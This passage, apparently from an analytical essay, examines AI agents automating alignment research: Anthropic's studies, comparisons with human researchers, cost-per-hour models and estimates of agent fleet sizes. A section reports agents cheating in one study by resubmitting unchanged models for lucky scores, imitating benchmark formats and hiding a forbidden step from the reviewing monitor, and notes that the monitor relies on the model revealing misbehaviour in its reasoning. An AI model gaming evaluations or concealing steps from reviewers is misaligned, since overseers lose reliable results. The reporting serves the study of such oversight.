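| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a gratuitous advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
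| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

These results generalised better than April's. For all ten flaws, models trained with the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better than the untrained ones in almost every audit with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates what happens.

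Using several benchmarks for each flaw seems to have mattered a lot. In a side experiment, three teams each optimized a single jailbreak benchmark. Every team raised its own score, but its winning method had almost no effect, on average, on the benchmarks the team hadn't seen.

The check for damage to other abilities was loose. Scores on a test of instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them the drop was about 10 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the check could only detect drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. It is therefore unclear whether the methods improved the models overall, even if the models lied less.

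In April, a method discovered on small models failed to help a production model. In August, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This was a more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

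This is the most impressive result in either study, though it is somewhat weaker than it looks. Scores came from Petri throughout, so the search optimized for the same kind of audit that was then used to evaluate the winning solution. Anthropic calls that solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, measured by the number of training examples. But the solution addressed only the ten flaws under study, so it did not replace the whole procedure.

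### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human baseline in August came from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the flaws. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten flaws and had up to eight hours for each. The study team turned the ideas into code and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven flaws, after an average of 6.4 hours. For five copies, that is 32 agent-hours, or $128 of inference at Chen and colleagues' rate of $4 an hour, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

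But each person got one attempt and never saw a result, while each team of agents could try a method, read the score and fix whatever had gone wrong about 150 times. On three of the seven flaws, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on other abilities, which may reflect the limits of a first attempt more than the quality of the ideas. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

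Anthropic's summary makes the difference between automated and human researchers look larger than it was. It reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers 20%. The 85% is the average of the agents' final results across several runs, while the 20% is the average of six human ideas, good and bad. According to the same summary, the agents' best method on deception was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

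So the study shows that the agents can run the loop of trying, debugging and trying again very cheaply, but not that they had better ideas. The AI researchers Owen interviewed spent most of their time on that loop.

### When convergence did no harm

Different starting points helped a great deal in April but made no visible difference in August. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty runs in which the agents chose their own direction. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues also gave each of the five copies a different human idea. These teams began with more variety but lost it within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all the teams worked mostly on a single family of methods, whether or not they had started from human ideas.

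The agents also converged on similar methods for other flaws. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But the teams that explored more widely did not score higher.

The two studies differ in too many ways for anyone to be sure why. The August agents ran on a newer model and could read a survey of the literature. The human ideas they received were also detailed proposals, and detailed ideas hadn't helped in April either. Another plausible reason is that published methods already worked fairly well on the August flaws, so agents would lose little by all settling on one of them. In April the known methods recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so a team that settled early was likely to choose a poor method.

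Even in August, the agents may have missed better methods because they converged on similar ones. In two extra runs, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge found surprising enough. The winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those from ordinary runs. In the Petri audits, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse.

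Neither study measured how much an additional copy helps, because neither ran the same task with different numbers of copies. Wen and colleagues tested only nine copies, though they suggest that thousands could in principle do months of human research in hours.

The available evidence suggests that the returns to more search on one problem fall quickly. On average, the August runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of their time. When Chen and colleagues audited four of the deception methods, the top-ranked method was no safer than one from the middle of the ranking. They scored 5.7 and 5.4 respectively on a ten-point scale where lower is safer, and the untrained model scored 7.5. In a week-long run on a model with 72 billion parameters, twelve copies found their best method with 80 hours left, then submitted 112 more without beating it. Chen and colleagues note that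 they audited very few methods, and that the small models or short training runs may have limited the scores.

If returns fall this fast, a lab with spare copies should put them on new problems instead of adding them to old ones. Each new problem needs its own benchmarks.

### Cheating and cost in the August study

The August set-up made it harder for agents to steal answers. They submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test questions. After each run, an AI monitor read the record of every attempt, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious records in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4%.

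In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. In ten cases the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these behaviors. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its flaw, and none won.

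The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor recognized. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning. The monitor might miss cheating by an agent that revealed less in its reasoning. The figure also doesn't show that agents had become more honest since April, because Wen and colleagues give no comparable rate and their agents had more opportunities to cheat.

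The $4 per agent-hour covers only API inference for the agent itself. It excludes the H200 chips used to train the models, and probably the agents that surveyed the literature and monitored the code. The $22 figure from April includes training, so the two figures do not show that agents became five times cheaper in four months. At $4 an hour, running five copies for the full 48 hours costs $960 per flaw, plus the cost of the experiments.

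### A score that a machine can compute

In both studies, a program could calculate how well a method had worked, usually within a few hours, so the agents could work for days without waiting for people. Anthropic says it chose the April problem for this reason, and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

People still had to use their judgement, but they did so before the agents started. Chen and colleagues read about 25 of a benchmark's examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting it, to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the flaw. In the April experiment, the researchers had worked hard to remove shortcuts from their tasks, but the agents found others. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would eventually help agents with problems that have no such score, where a person has to judge each result.

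Chen and colleagues expect problems even where a score exists, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Agents could then no longer test a new idea every half hour, and the authors worry that alignment would improve more slowly than capability.

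## What an hour of AI research costs

At Chen and colleagues' rates, an hour of an agent's work costs $4 and an hour of a person's costs $150, so the agent is almost forty times cheaper per hour. But it may take two hours to do what a person does in one, or it may fail, and somebody has to read the result to find out. A lab deciding whether to use agents needs the price of a human-equivalent hour, which can be many times the price of an agent-hour.

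### From an agent-hour to a human-equivalent hour

Suppose a lab gives an agent a task that would take a skilled person H hours. Let

- c be the price of an agent-hour,
- t the number of agent-hours in one attempt,
- w the hourly wage of the person who reviews the result,
- m the hours of review per attempt, and
- σ the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Every attempt costs c·t for the agent and w·m for the reviewer, whether or not it succeeds. If it fails, the lab tries again. The lab always pays for a first attempt, pays for a second with probability 1 − σ, for a third with probability (1 − σ)², and so on. The expected number of attempts is therefore

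1 + (1 − σ) + (1 − σ)² + … = 1/σ

and the expected cost of one successful task is

cost per success = (c·t + w·m) / σ

Dividing by H gives the cost of a human-equivalent hour. The derivation assumes that the reviewer catches every failure and never rejects good work, that the lab always retries, and that the agent has the same chance of success on each attempt.

Suppose an agent spends six hours on each attempt at a task that would take a person three hours, and a reviewer paid $150 an hour needs half an hour to judge the result. The six hours and the half hour are guesses. At $4 per agent-hour, each attempt costs $24 for the agent and $75 for the review, or $99 in total. If 46% of attempts succeed, the rate OpenAI reports for tasks of about this length, a success takes 2.2 attempts on average and costs $215, or about $72 per human-equivalent hour. That is about half the cost of a person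 at $150 an hour, whereas the agent's hourly rate alone is about a fortieth. The review accounts for three quarters of the total.

Anthropic's first experiment cost $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, the same task costs $450, or $150 per human-equivalent hour, which equals the human wage. This comparison slightly overstates the agent's relative cost, because the $22 also covers experiments, which a human researcher would have needed too.

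Neither price would necessarily hold for other kinds of research. An agent uses few tokens while it waits for a training run, so the $4 price is probably low partly because Chen and colleagues' agents spent so much time waiting. An agent that only read and wrote might cost considerably more per hour.

In this example, an agent needs about 13 hours per success, so each agent-hour produces 0.23 hours of human-equivalent work. A copy that ran all week would do about 39 human hours of work, roughly as much as one researcher. In the earlier model of research labour, q would be close to 1.

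The agent is cheaper than a person whenever

c·t + w·m < σ·w·H

The right-hand side is the average value of the human labour that an attempt saves, here 46% of $450, or $207. At $4 per agent-hour, the reviewer could spend up to 73 minutes on each attempt before the agent stopped saving money.

This break-even point stays the same even if the retrying assumption is badly wrong. Suppose the agent can always do 46% of such tasks and never the others. Retrying is then useless, so the lab hands every failure to a person. The average task costs $99 plus 54% of $450, or $114 per human hour of work. That is more than $72, but an attempt is still worth making if, and only if, it costs less than the labour it saves on average.

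The assumption of perfect review matters more. If the reviewer misses one failure in five, the lab accepts more results and its apparent cost drops from $72 to $58 per human-equivalent hour, but 19% of the accepted results are wrong. A lab that measured only the cost of accepted work would mistake this drop for a real saving.

### How often the agents succeed

In November 2026, OpenAI published its second report of the year on how coding agents were changing its research. The company estimated how often agents finished delegated tasks without anyone stepping in, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

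Agents' success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which serves trained models.

The table applies the formula to these rates, using the example's guesses that each human hour of work takes two agent-hours and ten minutes of review per attempt.

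| Task | Success rate | Cost per human-equivalent hour at $4 per agent-hour | At $22 per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 human hours, March | 23% | $143 | $300 |
| 2–4 human hours, October | 46% | $72 | $150 |
| 4–8 human hours, March | 13% | $254 | $531 |
| 4–8 human hours, October | 35% | $94 | $197 |
| Checks on training runs | 79% | $42 | $87 |
| Inference coding | 25% | $132 | $276 |

At March's success rates, a $4 agent is barely cheaper than a person on the shorter tasks and much more expensive on the longer ones. At October's, it is cheaper on both, at the same price per agent-hour. The real improvement may have been smaller than these rates suggest, because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over those months and researchers may have learned which jobs to delegate. The rates also cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, presumably those they thought an agent could do.

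OpenAI's first report, *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared in September and gave success rates for AI agents from January to July. To measure success, OpenAI used an AI classifier that reviewed the agents' sessions and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. The published rates exclude sessions whose outcome was uncertain. This is a reasonable way to get a clear figure, but much alignment research has uncertain outcomes, and there is no strong reason to expect agents to do equally well on it.

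The September report also counted successes in which a person had helped. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention adds to m because it takes a researcher's time, but it can cost less than letting the agent fail. For example, an unaided agent might succeed on a six-hour task 35% of the time, at a cost of $94 per human-equivalent hour. If half an hour of steering raised the success rate to 60%, the cost would fall to $76, and each success would take 20 agent-hours instead of 34.

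Reviewing may take longer than the example allows, because a plausible but mediocre result usually takes longer to reject than an experiment that crashes. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

### Longer tasks

A task twice as long gives an agent roughly twice as many chances to go wrong. The essay *Agent economics* draws on a 2025 analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who compared an agent to a radioactive atom. If there is a constant chance of a fatal mistake at each step, success falls exponentially with the length of the task. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at about a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. In symbols,

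σ = 2^(−H/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

With the same guesses as before, an attempt costs $33 per human hour of work, of which $8 pays for the agent and $25 for the review. The cost per human-equivalent hour is then

33 × 2^(H/h)

dollars. That is $66 for a task of one half-life, $132 for two and $264 for three. The agent becomes more expensive than a person at about 2.2 half-lives. If its compute were free, that limit would move only to 2.6 half-lives, whereas doubling the half-life would double the length of task for which the agent was worth using. *Agent economics* likewise treats the half-life as the only parameter that matters much.

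OpenAI's reported success rates fall less with task length than the half-life model predicts. In that model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks should become about 21% on the longer ones. The reported rate was 35%. For March, the model predicts about 5% on the longer tasks, and the reported rate was 13%. Researchers may delegate a long task only when it looks easy for its length, which could explain the difference. Agents may also notice and fix some of their own mistakes, which the half-life model doesn't account for.

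A lab can also divide a long task into pieces. An agent attempting a task of four half-lives in one go succeeds one time in sixteen. If someone checks the work after each quarter of the task and the agent repeats only the quarters that failed, it needs two attempts per quarter on average, so the whole task takes twice the agent time of a single attempt instead of sixteen times. This only works if a person can tell whether a quarter of a research project is right, which is easier for code than for an argument.

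In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examined what agents' computation costs, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Ord defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. This is closer to the cost of doing an hour's worth of human work than to the price of running an agent for an hour, but it leaves out review and failed attempts. Since half the attempts fail, counting them would double his figures.

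Ord worked from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. He couldn't use METR's total spending on each model, because METR runs models well past the point where more spending helps. The chart plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent per task. Each curve rises steeply and then flattens. Ord's "sweet spot" is the point on the way up where the model does an hour's worth of human work most cheaply. For the models on the chart, the cost of that hour's work ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

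Costs rose fast beyond the sweet spot. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. An attempt at a two-hour task therefore cost about $240, roughly 25 times the $10 for a 45-minute task, although the task was less than three times as long. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 per human hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer, and failed half the time.

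Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, even at their sweet spots. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use of agents to fall further behind METR's headline trend. But the chart covers few models, and he suspects that METR's estimated prices for the OpenAI models are several times too high.

One reply to Ord disputes this using METR's data. It found that as successive leading models handled longer tasks, the cost of using an agent at its time horizon rose no faster than the cost of paying a person to do the same tasks. Time horizons also grew almost as fast when the analysis capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost.

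Both sides could be partly right. Any one model gets very expensive near the limit of its ability, as GPT-5 did, and its successor can then do the same task easily. The dollar figures in Ord's chart are already out of date, but the shape of the curves probably isn't. A lab can keep research cheap by giving its agents tasks well within their limits, but solving the hardest problems as soon as possible means paying the steeply rising cost of work near those limits.

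### What OpenAI's researchers spend

The best public evidence on how much inference a leading lab uses comes from OpenAI's two reports. The September report ranked OpenAI's researchers by their use of coding agents and valued that use at API prices. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. For October, the median was $2,400. Udinmwen puts the top of the range at $23,000 a day. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and the figures leave out some usage.

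This use had grown from almost nothing. Willison (2026), a programmer, described the September report's chart on his weblog and read the median as about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. In early October, Emberson estimated the recent growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, using breakpoint fits, which let a trend line change slope partway through the data. The October median, which OpenAI published later, agrees well with that estimate, since the median doubled twice in about two months, from $600 to $2,400. The trend can't last long, because after another year of monthly doubling the median researcher would be using nearly $10 million of inference a day.

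OpenAI also reported that until June 2026 the agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked, but that by mid-August the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. That is 24.8 agent-hours, or about one agent running day and night for each person at work. By October, according to The Rundown AI, researchers used an average of 5.7 agent-workdays each, and over two thirds of them averaged a daily peak of four or more simultaneous agents.

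OpenAI's $600 is a median, while its 24.8 hours is an average over the whole organisation, including the heaviest users, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the cost of an agent-hour. The result, $24, is misleadingly close to the $22 from Anthropic's first experiment. Suppose five researchers spend $100, $300, $600, $2,000 and $7,000 a day, and their agents run for an average of 24.8 hours per researcher, or 124 hours in all. The median spend is $600, but the total is $10,000, so an agent-hour costs about $81.

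For the same reason, these figures don't show whether agent-hours became more expensive between August and October. Median spending quadrupled while average running time less than doubled. The agents may have used more inference per hour, or the typical researcher may have been catching up with colleagues who already ran many agents.

At $150 an hour, an eight-hour day of a researcher's time costs $1,200. The median researcher's inference cost about half of that in August and twice as much in October. At the 90th percentile in August, inference cost nearly six times a researcher's wages. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI probably pays its staff more than $150 an hour and doesn't pay API prices for its own models.

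OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, compared with the 10 to 25% that Anthropic's alignment managers had offered a year earlier. At $150 an hour, a team of ten that gave up four people would save $4,800 a day in wages. If each of the remaining six used October's median of $2,400 of inference a day, the team would spend $14,400 a day at list prices, three times what it saved. The trade would break even if researchers cost $450 an hour, or if OpenAI's own inference cost were a third of the list price.

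A discount of that size is possible. According to The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* (2026), OpenAI had cut its inference costs by more than half through internal optimisations. However, the respondents weren't spending their own money and didn't have to make the trade. The lab may also value speed more than the wages it saves, in which case it could sensibly pay more for an agent than for the people the agent replaces.

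### Cheaper tokens and more of them

Epoch AI thinks Ord underestimates how quickly prices fall. According to gu-log's summary, *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), it estimates that the inference cost of reaching a given level of capability drops five- to tenfold each year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. Better hardware for running agents contributes to the fall. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while their peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work.

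In the three-hour example, cutting the price of an agent-hour from $4 to 40 cents reduces the cost of a human-equivalent hour only from $72 to $56, because the reviewer still costs $75 per attempt. Doubling the success rate would lower the cost much more, because it saves both agent time and reviewing time.

A price rise has a larger effect. With the tenfold increase that Dwarkesh Patel considered, a human-equivalent hour would cost $228, including failures and reviews, well above the $150 wage. A severe enough chip shortage could therefore make people cheaper than agents again for tasks like this one, unless the agents had become more reliable by then.

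But labs put the savings toward more capability and more use. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use rose almost fiftyfold between April and October, while the cost of any given capability was presumably falling. Much of that growth came from people delegating more tasks, but it also makes sense to use more inference on each task when inference is cheap and reviewers are expensive.

Suppose that the agent in the example makes two independent attempts, and an automatic test passes a sound one to the reviewer if either is sound. The chance that the reviewer receives a sound result rises from 46% to 71%, and the cost of a human-equivalent hour falls from $72 to $58. With four attempts the cost rises to $62, because the extra agent time costs more than the reviewing it saves. At $22 per agent-hour, a second attempt raises the cost from $150 to about $160. The calculation depends on having a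 test that can recognise a sound result, which Anthropic's experiments had.

Compared with one attempt per review, two attempts reduce the cost of each success by 19% but raise the agent-hours it takes from 13 to 17, so a lab with a fixed number of chips can produce about 23% fewer results. A lab that has spare reviewers and can't get more chips should go back to one attempt per review, even though each result will cost more.

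## How many AI researchers a fleet of chips can run

Published estimates of how many AI workers one company could run range from about a hundred thousand to hundreds of millions. They concern different years and different models, but people also calculate the number in three different ways:

- From money: copies = budget per hour ÷ cost of an agent-hour. This assumes that the price of an agent-hour reflects what a copy costs the lab to run.
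- From token throughput: copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy. This assumes that someone has measured a similar model on similar chips, doing similar work.
- From training compute: copies = the number that the chips which trained the model could run once training ends. This assumes that chips run a model about as efficiently as they train it.

### From a budget to a number of copies

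Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. OpenAI's total is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its chips use. The median estimates for the other leading labs are 1.6 million at Google DeepMind, 1.2 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. These totals cover training, research and serving customers.

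Suppose OpenAI gave 5% of its fleet, or 85,000 H100-equivalents, to agents doing safety research. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that share is worth $170,000 an hour, or about $1.5 billion a year. That would pay for 42,500 agents running at once at Chen and colleagues' rate of $4 per agent-hour, or about 7,700 at the $22 rate from Anthropic's first experiment.

The $2 an hour is an assumption, but OpenAI's spending implies a similar price. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts the 2025 budget at about $17 billion. OpenAI's fleet averaged perhaps a million H100-equivalents over 2025, so each cost about $1.90 an hour.

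If a chip-hour costs $2 and an agent-hour costs $4, each copy uses the equivalent of two H100s. A lab that used 5% of its fleet this way could run one copy for every 40 H100-equivalents it has in total. That would be about 40,000 copies at Google DeepMind, 30,000 at Anthropic, 25,000 at Meta and 15,000 at SpaceXAI.

These numbers are probably too low, because they value the chips at roughly what the lab pays but the agents at what an outside customer pays, which includes the lab's margin. If Anthropic's 40% margin for 2025 applied to the $4, the true cost would be $2.40 and the same chips would run about 71,000 copies. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin on its GPT models is 50%, which would lower the cost to $2 and let the 85,000 chips run 85,000 copies.

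The same correction applies to only part of the $22, because that amount also covers experiments. The 7,700 copies therefore already have machines to run experiments on, while the 42,500 would need more chips for that.

Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, uses the same method to make a worldwide estimate. He estimates that about $6 of API use replaces an hour of expert human labour, on tasks that models already solve. An H100 cost about twice that per hour on Amazon's cloud, so he concludes that one chip can do an hour of expert work in half an hour. The roughly 4 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips installed at the end of 2024 could then do 8 million hours of human work every hour. From this he concludes that AI could replace about 1% of a billion knowledge workers.

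Two of his choices greatly affect the estimate. If a chip-hour costs $2 instead of about $12, the same $6 buys three hours of chip time, and the estimate falls from 8 million to 1.3 million. On the other hand, chips run all 168 hours of the week, while people work about 40, so an AI that does one hour of human work every hour matches about four full-time workers. The errors partly cancel, but they show that an estimate of this kind can easily change by a factor of four or six.

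### From tokens to copies

Estimates based on throughput don't use prices. The most direct evidence comes from a hardware benchmark that Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced in June. The benchmark replays recorded sessions of up to 200 turns in which coding agents fixed problems in public software. It adds simulated agents until the system becomes too slow, then records the largest number the system could serve at an acceptable speed. The system runs DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights.

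According to NVIDIA, a GB300 chip supported 57.5 agents at 30 tokens per second each, while an older H200 supported 1.4. Epoch AI rates chips by peak 8-bit arithmetic, which makes a GB300 about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an H200 one. A fleet of 85,000 H100-equivalents would therefore run about 2 million agents if it were all GB300s, and 119,000 if it were all H200s.

The H100-equivalent is evidently a poor unit for counting copies, since two fleets of the same nominal size differ here by a factor of 16 in how many they can run. Some of that difference comes from tuning rather than hardware. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the older H200 system and warns that its setup may have more room for improvement.

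Memory explains much of the rest. An agent's context is everything it has read and written so far, and the chip stores a processed form of it, called the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing the whole session for every new token. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed their own firm's coding sessions, with a median context of 88,000 tokens, on the same family of DeepSeek models. Eight B300 chips held about 43 million tokens of cache and handled a load of 384 sessions. Eight B200s, which have less memory, held 22 million tokens at a load of 196. Both come to about 112,000 tokens of cache per session. An agent that has been working on a research problem for a day may need much more than that, which would leave less memory for other copies.

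Epoch AI reached similar totals with a calculation calibrated on real tests. Epoch estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips produces 400,000 output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6, another open model, when each request has 8,000 tokens of input. The 85,000 H100-equivalents would fill about 470 such racks, which could run 5.4 million copies at 35 tokens per second each. With 25,000 tokens of input the number falls to 1.6 million, and with 128,000 it falls to 135,000. The last figure is probably too low for agents, because the calculation treats every request as new, while an agent can reuse most of its cache from one turn to the next.

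All of these are counts of copies, whereas Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* converts tokens into human labour. It starts from the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for inference in autumn 2025. It estimates that OpenAI produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on the arithmetic those chips can do and, separately, on the number of ChatGPT messages.

The harder step is estimating how many tokens a day's work takes. People think at about 380 words a minute, which is 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing the fleet's daily token output by that gives 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for a working day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% range of 400,000 to about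 300 million. On 85,000 chips the median would be about 1.2 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the models can already do, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could staff a research field of that size.

The token counts allow a rough check on the earlier estimate that an agent-hour yields 0.23 hours of human work. A copy running at 35 tokens per second produces 126,000 tokens an hour. If an hour of human work takes between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, an agent-hour yields between 0.13 and 1.26 hours of human work.

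### From the training run

The oldest of the three calculations uses no data about prices or serving speeds. *Counting AGIs*, which compares several such estimates, describes a version by Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy. He assumed that GPT-4's training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. He estimated that GPT-4 needs 10¹² operations to produce a token. The training chips could therefore produce 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each.

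The size of the model drops out of this calculation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, and running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If training lasted T seconds and used D tokens, and each copy runs at v tokens per second, then

copies = 3D / (T × v)

Davidson's assumptions imply 10 trillion tokens of training data, which gives the same 300,000. The formula also explains his forecast that the number of copies would grow tenfold with each generation, because he assumed ten times as much training data each time and a training run of the same length. The larger model takes more compute to run, but the lab also needed more chips to train it.

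The result depends heavily on what counts as one worker. From the same estimate of GPT-4's training chips, *Counting AGIs* gets 518,000 workers if each must produce about 13 tokens per second, and 5.9 million if each need only match a human typist. Both figures assume that GPT-4 uses a tenth of its parameters for each token. If it used all of them, both would be a tenth as large.

The weakest assumption is that chips work as efficiently in inference as in training. Epoch AI assumes that inference uses 5 to 30% of a chip's peak arithmetic, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. A common assumption for training is 40%. Labs also now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores, so the ratio of six operations for training to two for inference no longer describes all of training.

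### Why the answers differ so much

The table applies the three methods to the same 85,000 H100-equivalents. For the training method, it assumes that the chips reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed and run Davidson's version of GPT-4.

| Method | Main assumption | Simultaneous copies |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $22 per agent-hour, including experiments | 7,700 |
| Money | $4 per agent-hour | 42,500 |
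| Money | $4, less a 50% margin | 85,000 |
| Throughput | DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s, 30 tokens per second | 119,000 |
| Throughput | Kimi K2.6 on GB200s, long contexts, 35 tokens per second | 135,000 |
| Throughput | DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s, 30 tokens per second | 2 million |
| Training compute | GPT-4, 10 tokens per second | 3.4 million |
| Throughput | Kimi K2.6 on GB200s, short contexts, 35 tokens per second | 5.4 million |

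The highest figure is 700 times the lowest. Much of the difference comes from the choice of model. The money figures are for copies of Claude Opus, and the throughput figures are for open models that are probably cheaper to run. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5's price per output token was 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's. If half of GPT-5.5's price is margin and Kimi's maker sells close to cost, GPT-5.5 costs almost four times as much to run. That would cut the 2 million agents on GB300s to about 500,000. The newest models may need even more hardware. Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's largest models in the same range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and doesn't fit on a single B200 server.

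The figure of 500,000 is about six times the money-based estimate of 85,000. A real fleet contains older chips, and a lab can't keep every chip at its maximum load all day. Research agents may also need longer contexts than the benchmark's average of 27,000 tokens. About 100,000 copies seems a reasonable guess for a frontier model on this share of OpenAI's fleet, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

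Even the low end of 20,000 copies could do the work of twice as many people as the leading AI labs employ. Epoch AI put the labs' total staff at around 10,000, many of whom aren't researchers. The comparison assumes that a copy running all week does about as much as one person, which was true of the three-hour tasks in the earlier cost example but may not hold for alignment research in general. The fleet has also grown since the end of 2025. Five per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 would pay for about 71,000 copies at $4 an hour, before any correction for margins.

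### The forecast in AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. In a supplement called *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. His detailed table gives somewhat lower figures of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second.

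The forecast assumes that the company has 15 million H100-equivalents, about 15 to 20% of the world's supply, so the 6% comes to roughly a million. It also assumes that most of the copies run on inference chips designed in-house, which move twice as much data per second as ordinary chips with the same arithmetic speed, and that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. Dean assumes that alignment gets 3% of the company's internal work, though he calls his section on how the company divides its compute a best guess. If the same share applied to the copies, 18,000 of the 600,000 would do alignment research.

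Dean's prediction about fleets has held up well so far. He expected the leading company to use an average of a million H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI started that year with 386,000 and ended it with 1.7 million, which averages to about a million. OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and it would have to almost triple each year to reach 15 million by the end of 2027. OpenAI's spending commitment for 2026 is well above the $30 billion in Dean's forecast. OpenAI also had around 10 to 15% of the world's chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

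The number of tokens Dean expects from each chip no longer looks extreme either. His 600,000 copies would produce about 260 tokens per second for each H100-equivalent, with contexts of 20,000 tokens. By Epoch AI's estimates, today's GB200s produce more than twice as many when running Kimi K2.6 with slightly longer contexts, though the model he assumes is larger.

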